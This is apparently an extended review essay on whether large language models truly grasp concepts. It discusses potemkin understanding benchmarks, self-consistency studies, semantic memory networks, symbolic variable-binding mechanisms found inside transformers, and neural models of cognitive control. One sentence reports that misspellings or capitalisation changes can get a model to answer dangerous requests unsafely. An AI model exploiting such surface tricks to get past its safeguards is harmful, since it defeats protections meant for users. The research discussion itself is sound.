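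*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. "Potemkin understanding", named after the facades of Potemkin villages, means answering the questions that would prove understanding in a person while misusing the concept elsewhere. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to finish a third line so that it rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme when asked.

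### The keystone argument

No exam can cover every use of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every valid use of the concept and 0 to every invalid one. Call the correct interpretation f₀, and let H be the set of all interpretations that a person might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, for which the following is true:

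if f belongs to H, and f(x) = f₀(x) for every x in S, then f = f₀

Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. But this guarantee covers only the interpretations in H, so a model with an interpretation that no person would hold could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

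The logic is sound, but the experiment depends on having a real keystone, and the researchers chose the definition. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions they can't apply all the time. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. People with brain damage are another exception. The stroke patient who listed a koala, a cat and a dog as birds probably still knew what a bird was.

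Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede the point. They also tried requiring a model to classify some examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, and measured how often it then answered ten further questions correctly. The rate was 0.19 when only a correct definition was required and 0.40 when four correct classifications were required as well. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, though, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each question would do so only about 20% of the time.

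### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme; nine ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined every concept, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then did three kinds of task:

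- *Classify*: decide whether something is an example of the concept.
- *Generate*: produce an example that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that includes dialogue and the word "gravity".
- *Edit*: change or complete a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, the researchers double this share. The answer is either yes or no, so a model that guesses will be wrong half the time, and doubling gives guessing a score of 1. A model that misclassifies 20 out of 100 examples therefore has a potemkin rate of 0.40. The researchers don't double the rates for the other two tasks, where lucky guesses are much less likely.

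| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

(The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but its own figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

According to the LessWrong post, doubling makes the numbers bigger and harder to interpret. That criticism is fair for classification, where a reader could easily think 0.55 means models were wrong more often than right. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled, so models did fail 40% of those questions.

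The post's complaint that there is no human baseline is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with selected examples and didn't give people the test. Some examples are convincing, such as when GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Other tasks would be hard for many people who know the concept well. One is to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, sometimes without repeating any number.

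The results by domain suggest that such demands matter a great deal. This table averages the seven models' error rates, with the doubling removed.

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were fairly good at recognising examples of game theory concepts but very bad at producing them, while for psychological biases they were better at producing examples than recognising them. The game theory tasks required models to handle several numerical conditions at once, which is partly a test of execution. To classify biases, models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each post and the majority decided the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be on posts that experts would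 also disagree about.

### Models that contradict themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but stable representation of it, like the student with the eight-syllable line, or one that changes from one use to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they then showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept.

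On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which the paper doubles to get an incoherence score of 0.22. The paper's claim that models contain "conflicting representations of the same idea" depends on this result. But the rate varied widely between models, and the differences didn't match how well the models classified the benchmark's examples. The table again shows error rates without doubling.

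| Model | Contradicted its own example | Misclassified the benchmark's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 24% |

GPT-4o made about as many classification errors as Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. If incoherent concepts caused most of these errors, it should have made far more than the other two. Incoherence may still play a part, because a model can choose easy examples and be consistent on those but inconsistent on harder ones. But the experiment doesn't show that incoherence explains the potemkin rates.

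A model can also contradict itself in two ways. It may write a good example and wrongly reject it, or write a bad one and rightly reject it. GPT-4o did the second with "soft". It explained the rhyme scheme and judged the rhyme correctly, but produced the wrong word. This looks more like trouble producing a rhyme than a confused idea of what rhyme is. The poem's other two line endings, "frost" and "lost", sound much more like "soft" and may have led the model to the wrong rhyme.

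The researchers also used self-grading to estimate a minimum potemkin rate on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. After a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error, then graded both versions. Its grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which gives a potemkin rate of 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the method would miss any case in which a model approved its own wrong answer.

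It is a lower bound only if every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding a concept. In the paper's example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Claude may not have a coherent concept of cousins, but it may equally have lost count of the generations, which is an error of execution.

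### An intact concept or a memorised definition?

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it may have an intact concept but fail to apply it, as when it explains how to compare decimals and then compares them wrongly. Alternatively, it may have memorised the definition as text, like a familiar Wikipedia passage, without ever having a coherent concept.

If a model has the concept but struggles to apply it, its errors should increase with the demands of the task, and when it misuses the concept in one task, it should often use it correctly in another. It should also recognise many of its bad examples as bad, and thinking should help. If the model has only memorised the definition, it should contradict itself even about simple examples that it chose. When it misuses the concept in one task, it should misuse it in the others too, and thinking should help much less because the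 model has no coherent concept to work from.

Most published results fit the first interpretation better. The contrast between game theory and psychological biases shows how strongly errors depend on the task. Thinking also seems to reduce contradictions. DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before answering, contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which also does, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

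The best evidence that models memorise definitions is that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted almost a third of their own examples. In game theory, Claude did so 52% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even these scores don't measure how many of the examples were bad and rightly rejected.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit either interpretation well. It almost never contradicted itself, but it misclassified nearly a quarter of the benchmark's examples. It also failed 52% of the editing questions, compared with 36% for V3. R1 may have had stable but wrong ideas of some concepts. Disputed answers could also explain some of these errors, since R1 misclassified 41% of the examples of biases but only 9% of those in game theory.

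In the patient studies, failing the same items in every task was a sign of lost knowledge. Applying the same analysis to models would be a better way to decide, because it would show whether a model that can't recognise a haiku also can't write one. Averages for whole domains can't show this, but Mancoridis and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check each concept separately.

### Results from 2026

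The potemkin rates come from models that are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the 32-concept benchmark on 2026 models. The closest thing to an update is a paper with the same lead author. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were self-consistent on 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks.

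| What the model produced and then checked | How often it agreed with itself |
|---|---|
| An example of the concept | 94% |
| A non-example | 83% |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% |
| A list of examples | 80% |

For single examples and non-examples, that is an average disagreement of 11–12%, almost the same as in 2025. This doesn't mean that models haven't improved, because the 2026 prompts asked for examples that weren't the textbook ones and covered different concepts. GPT-4o was tested in both studies. Its answers contradicted each other 32% of the time in 2025, but in 2026 they were almost perfectly consistent on several of the tests about examples and properties. The same model can evidently look coherent or incoherent depending on the concepts and the wording, so neither study's figure is a good estimate of how often models misuse concepts.

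Some disagreements may also reflect strict checking, since one doubtful item is enough to make a model reject a whole list. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, and then said that not all of these attributes applied. A general tendency to answer yes would instead make a model look more consistent than it is. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

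They also found that consistency does not guarantee correctness. More consistent models repeated more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. This link appeared only when comparing different models, not when comparing one model's performance across concepts. Excluding one test, in which models wrote deliberately incomplete explanations and then judged whether they were incomplete, made the link much weaker. With so few models, the evidence for a trade-off is tentative, but it fits DeepSeek-R1's earlier results, which combined high consistency with many errors.

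*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found that current models often overlook their own mistakes. Models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned about worlds with different physical laws, such as one where force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a mistake, the model failed to notice it when assessing its own work. Missing a mistake could mean that the model lacks the concept, but it doesn't prove this, since people overlook their own arithmetic mistakes too. The sample is also tiny. Still, the result means that GPT-4o's correct verdict on "soft" may not be typical.

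Models also still make mistakes with very simple concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on grid puzzles that each depend on one basic idea. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, solved 83% of the puzzles about finding a centre but only 36% of those about whether things are the same or different. The older Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, solved 25% and 5%, so progress has been fast. Any of these models could presumably define "same". But to solve a puzzle, a model must also work out that the puzzle depends on sameness and then draw the right grid, so it may fail for reasons other than the concept itself.

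Training can bring the answers a model produces closer to its judgments of answers. The method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the models worse at judging. This gives some hope of fixing the problem without adding a new component, although better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better concepts.

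### When categories turn into associations

A coherent concept should also fit with related concepts. A doctor is a kind of medical professional, which is a different relationship from that between a doctor and a hospital. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) asked whether language models distinguish such relationships. They built semantic memory networks, which are maps of words joined by their relationships, for people and for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

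Each map had three layers covering roughly the same 12,000 words. The first linked each word to words that came to mind on hearing it, such as "doctor" to "sick" and "cure". The second linked each word to the words in its definition. The third linked each word to its synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms, such as "doctor" to "physician" and "neurologist". The researchers then merged the most similar layers and measured how much information about the structure they lost by doing so.

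The human map was best with all three layers (associations, categories and definitions) separate. In both models, the association and category layers could be merged with little loss, while the definition layer stayed separate. When the models had to name category relations, they often gave associations instead. For example, "chair" has no opposite, but the models were likely to give one, such as "table".

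Abramski and colleagues suggest that the models lack some of the taxonomic knowledge people have. That would support the idea that a model can have good definitions without a coherent system of concepts behind them. But the answer "table" could also reflect a failure of control. The model may encode the fact that chairs have no opposite and still produce the strongest association because the prompt calls for an answer. Asking directly whether "chair" has an opposite would help separate these explanations.

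The comparison has other weaknesses. Both models are small, and Abramski and colleagues warn that different prompts might have produced different maps. The "human" definitions and categories also came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by specialists, while the associations came from thousands of ordinary volunteers, so the human layers would probably be distinct however people's memories are organised. Each model supplied all three layers itself. A fairer test would also ask ordinary people for the opposite of "chair", since some of them might well say "table".

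### Do categories, properties and similarities agree?

Measurements inside models are more favourable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used one set of representations from Llama 3 70B to predict three kinds of human judgement: how similar two things are, which category they belong to, and how they rank on various properties. A coherent concept should support all three. The representations also matched human categories more clearly than those produced by older methods of turning words into numbers. But researchers extracted the representations with their own tools, and a model may not use them as well when it answers a question.

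*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal features that a much smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, used when asked for the class, order and family of 26 animals. The features for an animal's class were generally among those for its order, which were in turn among those for its family. The features alone were enough to reconstruct a very accurate grouping by class, with some notable mistakes at the finer levels. Yet the model couldn't reliably name the groups when asked. Its knowledge was better organised than its answers suggested, as one would expect if the main problem were applying that knowledge.

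*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its test replaces the specific category in a question with broader ones that include it and checks whether a model's answers stay consistent. According to the title, training on images as well as text made models better at using their knowledge of categories but left the knowledge itself much the same.

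Tests of behaviour are less reassuring. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models were given lists of examples in Italian and had to pick each list's category. They did better with everyday categories such as "fir" than with broader ones such as "plant". Anyone who knows that something is a fir and that firs are plants can infer that it is a plant. The researchers suggest that models may have seen the examples more often alongside the everyday word. If so, the models were relying on association where a simple inference would have been enough.

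*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports "profound conceptual inconsistency" when models make judgements across a hierarchy of concepts. Only one of the methods tested improved both the models' consistency and their agreement with human judgements. It left the model unchanged and made its judgements consistent afterwards by reasoning explicitly over the hierarchy. The thesis cautions that such strong constraints may make the method unsuitable for broader tasks. The method also requires an existing hierarchy.

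## Must rule-applying machinery be added, or do neural networks learn it?

One simple way to add rules from outside is to correct a model's judgements afterwards by reasoning over a hierarchy. Researchers were debating whether neural networks need that kind of help long before language models existed. In the 1980s, critics argued that thought depends on symbols and rules, and that the networks of the time had neither. If they were right, and today's networks still lack both, the case for hybrids is strong.

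### Systematicity and variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known version of the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It starts from systematicity, meaning that a person who can think one thought can also think others built from the same parts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs".

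A symbolic system has this property automatically. It can store the pattern CHASE(x, y), in which x and y are variables that different items can fill. Assigning particular items to them is called variable binding. Setting x to "dogs" and y to "cats" gives "dogs chase cats", and swapping the two gives "cats chase dogs". The same operation builds both sentences, so a system that can build one can build the other.

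Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in a traditional neural network guarantees that learning the right response to "dogs chase cats" will give it a sensible response to "cats chase dogs." They concluded that such networks weren't viable models of the mind.

Gary Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) centres the argument on variables and rules. A rule such as "the third item repeats the first" applies to any items, including ones the learner has never met. Someone who learns it from "ba du ba" and "ki mo ki" can complete "fe lo" with "fe". A learner who knows only which syllables usually follow which cannot, because "fe" and "lo" are new. Marcus and colleagues had already used patterns like these with seven-month-old infants in 1999, as evidence that people process symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues,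 2025) lists the book among works holding that human-like abstraction needs innate machinery for processing symbols.

### What the argument would prove

If human thought is systematic and an ordinary network is systematic only by luck, then an explanation of thought has to include something that binds items to variables, as well as connections between simple units.

That conclusion leaves open what the machinery is made of. Brains are networks of neurons, so any symbol processing that people do must run on neurons. An artificial network might also implement a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for this possibility.

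The argument also leaves open where the machinery comes from. It could be innate, a network could acquire it in training, or an engineer could attach it as a separate component. Only the last would make the system a hybrid. Systematicity therefore supports hybrids only if training can't produce the machinery, or can't make it reliable enough.

Critics have also attacked the original premises. One common reply, according to Griffiths and colleagues, is that some specialised networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Another is that people are less systematic than they claimed. Language models have made the first reply much stronger. They can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have seen in training. Even for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure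 that appeared nowhere in its training data.

The behaviour isn't always systematic, though. Griffiths and colleagues note that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. They also report that neither newer architectures nor perfectly systematic training data are enough on their own for a network to generalise systematically. Meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks and so learns how to learn new ones, has worked better.

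A network that binds items to variables and one that relies on a very large stock of associations may give the same answers most of the time, so researchers have to look at what happens inside the networks to tell them apart.

### How numbers can record who chased whom

A network represents a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that the simplest way to combine words, adding their vectors, ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping track of which item goes where.

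One solution is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed in 1990. Each item (a "filler") and each position (a "role") has a vector. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a grid, and the sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

Take the smallest possible case, leaving out the verb. Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs be (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1). With a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role, the two sentences come out differently:

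| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Here the first column contains the subject, which is (1, 0), or cats, in the first sentence and (0, 1), or dogs, in the second. So a set of ordinary numbers can hold variables and their values without any visible symbols. In a real network the numbers would also be stretched and rotated, and nobody could identify the structure by eye.

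McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks do this without being designed to. They trained a second model, whose representations had exactly this form, to match a network's own representations as closely as possible. When they replaced the network's representations with these imitations, its behaviour changed little, if at all. This worked for small networks that manipulated lists. The researchers also found the structure in seven language models and studied one of them, GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

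They also edited the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the network uses the structure, which a close imitation alone wouldn't have shown.

The imitation also matched the network on sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the imitation's training sentences had used the word only in other roles. This shows that the network combines fillers and roles consistently, instead of storing "scientist as subject" as a separate item. It doesn't test whether the network can generalise, because the network had presumably seen "scientist" as a subject many times in its own training.

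This answers the classical argument's point about binding, but it answers the point about rules less well. The imitation replaces the network's representations and leaves the rest of the network to process them, and representing which word is the subject is not the same as having a rule that acts on subjects.

### How Llama completes a pattern

To look for a learned rule in a neural network, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. The pattern was either ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, or ABB, in which it repeats the second. They picked the items at random from English words and word parts in the model's vocabulary, so the model could not use associations between them to find the answer. It completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

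A prompt might look like this:

*iron table iron, river spoon river, cloud lemon …*

The answer is "cloud". Yang and colleagues propose that the model reaches this answer in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads. Every layer has many heads working in parallel, and each head sets how much weight each earlier token gets.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, replace words with variables. At the second "iron", these heads attend to the first "iron". What they pass on is mainly where the match was, and much less which word it was. The same thing happens at the second "river". Both words now have a similar representation, which amounts to "same as the first item", or A.
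2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of variables. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each complete example. Both of those words carry the variable A, so the prediction is another A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the word in the A position of the unfinished example, which is "cloud", and the model produces it.

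Programmers will recognise the last step as looking up the value of a variable. The middle step most resembles applying a rule, since it works on A and B whatever words they stand for.

### Swapping the variable and keeping the word

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used patching, which means copying activity from a model's processing of one prompt into its processing of another. The choice of prompts is the clever part. For the prompt above, the partner would be:

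*table iron iron, spoon river river, lemon cloud …*

This prompt follows the ABB pattern, and its answer is also "cloud". The complete examples still end in "iron" and "river", but those words now repeat the second item instead of the first, so they stand for the variable B.

Suppose the researchers copy the activity at "iron" and "river" from the second prompt into the first. If the heads there represent particular words, nothing much should change, because the words are the same. If they represent variables, the model should now treat the first prompt as an ABB pattern and answer "lemon". Neither prompt has "lemon" as its correct answer, so the patch can't work by just copying an answer across.

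The patches pushed the model towards the answer the variable account predicts. The effect appeared first in early layers, at the last word of each complete example, and then in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the first two stages require. In a separate test, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished example. This swap affected late layers, where the retrieval heads should be.

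Patching shows that changing these heads is enough to shift the answer. To test whether the heads are also necessary, Yang and colleagues switched off the most influential heads of each type, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause a similar drop.

This evidence has limits. The patching score measures how far the model's preference moved between two answers, not the share of answers that changed, and it is averaged over 20 prompts that the model had already answered correctly. The variables also aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two types of head still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this remaining information might explain content effects, such as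 accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true.

Yang and colleagues think the results count against Marcus's claim that the machinery must be innate, and in favour of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought needs machinery of this kind. Griffiths and colleagues think instead that symbols describe the problems minds have to solve, while networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds solve them. Taylor Webb co-wrote both papers, so the difference is more an unsettled question about when a network counts as running a symbolic system rather than approximating one than a dispute between rival camps. It makes little difference to someone deciding whether to attach a solver, because both groups accept that training can produce something that does the job of variables.

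### Where the mechanism comes from

A transformer has built-in structure before any training. Attention compares tokens with one another, which helps it detect when two of them match, and it separates the information used to find a token from the information retrieved. Marcus could fairly reply that this amounts to innate symbol machinery.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested that possibility by training small networks from scratch on a similar task. Each prompt, such as "iron table iron cloud lemon", had one complete example followed by an unfinished one. Their standard network was a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2.

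Their main measure is the flip rate. They averaged a network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. Then they took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average. The prompt counted as flipped if the network then answered "lemon" instead of "cloud". A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule separately from the words and uses it to choose an answer.

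They varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Words that only ever appear in one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

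The first row is the least surprising, since networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, leaving no general rule to find. The vocabulary result is more informative because networks trained with 100 words got new prompts right but had a flip rate of only 5%. They had found a statistical shortcut that worked on the task without representing the rule in a form that the researchers could swap.

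The comparison between two rules and ten is confounded by pattern length. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were longer patterns such as ABCBA.

Li and Webb then removed the features of the transformer that seemed most useful for processing symbols. A version with different weights at each position in the sequence still reached a flip rate of 100%, as did one that used the same projection to find information and to retrieve it. A third version, which compared tokens with a small learned network instead of the usual arithmetic, averaged about 90%.

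The final experiment replaced the transformer with a multilayer perceptron, an old, simple design in which numbers pass through a stack of layers with no mechanism for comparing tokens. It reached 100% in all five runs. It needed roughly 40,000 training steps, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer, so attention made learning faster but wasn't necessary. This is evidence against the view that symbol processing has to be built in, at least for rules this simple.

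Li and Webb conclude that data diversity is the main cause, but in their results training time and network size mattered too. Networks with small vocabularies often still developed the mechanism if training continued long after they had mastered the task. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, while a far smaller one with two layers was already at 96%. The smaller network may not have had room for the shortcut. Diversity seems to work by making shortcuts harder to use, and limiting a network's size may have a similar effect.

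### From short patterns to general reasoning

The networks that Li and Webb trained reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found in Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the representation of the last two words until the right one was in position to become the answer. So the evidence that diverse data cause symbolic mechanisms is much stronger for recognising a rule than for applying one the way a large model does.

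With only two possible rules, a network also needs to track just one two-valued variable, whether to copy the first word or the second. Li and Webb partly address this limitation with another task, in which a network reads something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must link each name to its description to answer "tall". Diversity mattered here as well, and a multilayer perceptron again reached a flip rate of 100%.

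The larger gap is that most of these tasks include no strong association that competes with the rule. Their random words, like the strings of Xs in the Stroop study, trigger no habitual response. A model can handle variables well in that setting and still fail to follow a rule when there is such competition. QwQ, for instance, could follow rules for unfamiliar symbols but rarely followed the rule when "+" was redefined as subtraction. Finding variables inside a model therefore doesn't show that its executive control is good.

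One of Li and Webb's experiments does let networks learn a shortcut instead of the rule. In the most biased training data, every word appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could identify the rule from the third word's usual role without comparing that word with the first two. Li and Webb then tested the networks with the roles reversed. Networks trained on this data failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but still followed the rule with 10,000, even though every word was in a role it had never had before. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since the network had to handle familiar parts in new positions. It also suggests that varied training can weaken a habit, though nobody has shown that this would work for the Stroop task in a large model.

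Success on short patterns also doesn't show that a model can apply rules reliably over a long task. Llama got 5% of these very simple patterns wrong, while a program of a few lines would get none wrong. At that error rate, the horizon formula gives a better-than-even chance of at least one mistake in 14 steps. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate adds up over a long enough task. One can accept that networks learn to apply rules, reject Zhang's claim that their architecture makes exact execution impossible, and still prefer a program for tasks that require exact results, such as payroll.

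### Control without a rule engine

Another common argument for hybrids, based on control rather than execution, is that language models need a symbolic component because they lose track of rules and symbolic programs never do. This assumes that executive control consists of applying symbolic rules, but the best-developed computer models of human control don't work that way.

*An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control*, by Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues, builds on a theory called guided activation. In a 1990 model of the Stroop task, separate pathways lead from written words and from ink colours to spoken responses. The word pathway is stronger because people have had more practice at reading. Another unit represents the task "name the colour" and boosts the colour pathway when active.

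Suppose, for illustration, that the written word "red" adds 3 units of support for saying "red", and green ink adds 1 unit for saying "green". The response is then "red". If the task unit boosts the colour pathway to 4, the response becomes "green". The word still adds its 3 units for "red", so it still interferes, as it does in people. Control needs no special mechanism in this theory, because the task unit influences other units the same way they influence each other.

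Patel and colleagues argue that transformers fail because an instruction is only a soft constraint. In guided activation, however, human control is also a soft constraint, a bias that works if it is strong enough and lasts. A language model's control could therefore be poor because the bias is too weak or fades over a long list. Better training or a change to the architecture might correct that, and neither would have to involve symbols.

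Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018), in *Concepts, Control, and Context*, modelled a harder case, in which the task gives no clue to what is relevant. Their network had a vocabulary of 64 words and had to choose which of four options was most related to a given word. For "bank", the options might be "bus", "river", "orange" and "boot". "Bank" had appeared more often in its financial sense during training, so the network on its own tended to settle on that meaning and had trouble selecting "river".

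The control mechanism is a feedback loop. At first the network processes "bank" together with all four options, giving each option equal weight. "River" fits one of the meanings of "bank" and the others fit none, so the network's prediction for "river" rises slightly. The loop then gives "river" more weight, which pushes the network further towards the riverside meaning and raises the prediction again. The weight of option *j* is

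I_j = e^(200P_j) / (sum of e^(200P_k) over the four options)

where P is the network's current prediction for an option. The large constant makes the loop very sensitive. If the prediction for "river" is 0.03 and the other three are at 0.02, "river" already gets 71% of the weight. When the researchers fixed all four weights at 25%, the network did much worse at finding the less common meanings, so the feedback was doing real work.

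Hoffman and colleagues could then damage the model's control and knowledge separately. They impaired control by removing the loop and making the final choice noisier, and knowledge by cutting 30% of the connections into and out of the hub that stored the concepts. They compared the model's results on a test of which words have similar meanings with those of 13 patients with semantic aphasia and 13 with semantic dementia.

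| | Words used in many different contexts | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged control, and semantic aphasia | Much harder | Slightly harder |
| Damaged knowledge, and semantic dementia | No reliable effect | Much harder |

The researchers set the amount of damage to match the patients' overall accuracy, but they didn't fit the model to these patterns. The model therefore reproduces the main contrast between the two disorders without any component that manipulates symbols. So a dissociation between control and knowledge, in patients or in language models, is not evidence that control is symbolic.

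A defender of hybrids could point out that the network didn't learn the feedback loop. Hoffman and colleagues wrote the formula and added it to the model. The loop adjusts weights and contains no information about banks or rivers, so it isn't a solver. It shows that adding machinery for control is a different proposal from adding symbols.

Other simulations let the network learn how to use a control signal. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) describes work from 2021 that compared seven network designs. Each network received an item's features in one of three artificial senses, along with a signal showing which sense to respond in. It had to output only the features the task called for, while learning which items were alike across all three senses.

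All the designs could learn the tasks, but the best concepts came from a single deep hub that combined all the senses. As in the simulations that Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe, concepts were also better when the control signal didn't act directly on the hub. The signal worked best on the outer layers, near the senses.

Damage to this network again produced two kinds of error. Noise in the control signal made it respond with features that were true of the item but irrelevant to the task. Damage to the hub more often made it give features that were relevant but false. The first kind of error resembles that of the stroke patient who drifted from birds to cats and dogs. It came from disrupting a learned influence on the network, which contained no rule that the damage could have erased.

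These are small models of the human brain, and their success doesn't prove that control works the same way in a transformer. The researchers also gave each model its task, whereas a language model often has to start by inferring from a sentence what somebody wants. Still, these models are enough to show that weak control doesn't necessarily mean a network lacks symbols.

Giallanza and colleagues add a reason to doubt that control can be added separately. A task unit can boost colours only if the network already represents colours as a category. Someone moving a piano needs to group it with other heavy things, such as a sofa, while someone choosing an instrument needs to group it with the guitar. Knowledge supplies these categories, and control selects among them. A model told to list only capitals, or a rule engine given that instruction, needs a usable concept of a capital city before it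 can favour Canberra over Sydney.

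## What does a symbolic module repair, and which errors remain?

In most hybrids, the language model formalises the problem, supplying the concepts and facts that the rules work on. A solver then derives the answer, and the model reports it in ordinary language. The solver takes over the execution, but the model can still mistranslate the problem or misreport the result.

### One rule, two translations

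Suppose a building has the rule "no one enters without a badge", and Ana has a badge. The rule doesn't settle whether she entered, because she may have stayed at home.

A model might translate the rule in either of two ways:

- badge → entry: anyone who has a badge enters.
- entry → badge: anyone who enters has a badge.

Only the second is correct. To answer the question, the solver assumes first that Ana entered, then that she didn't, and checks whether each assumption contradicts the statements it was given.

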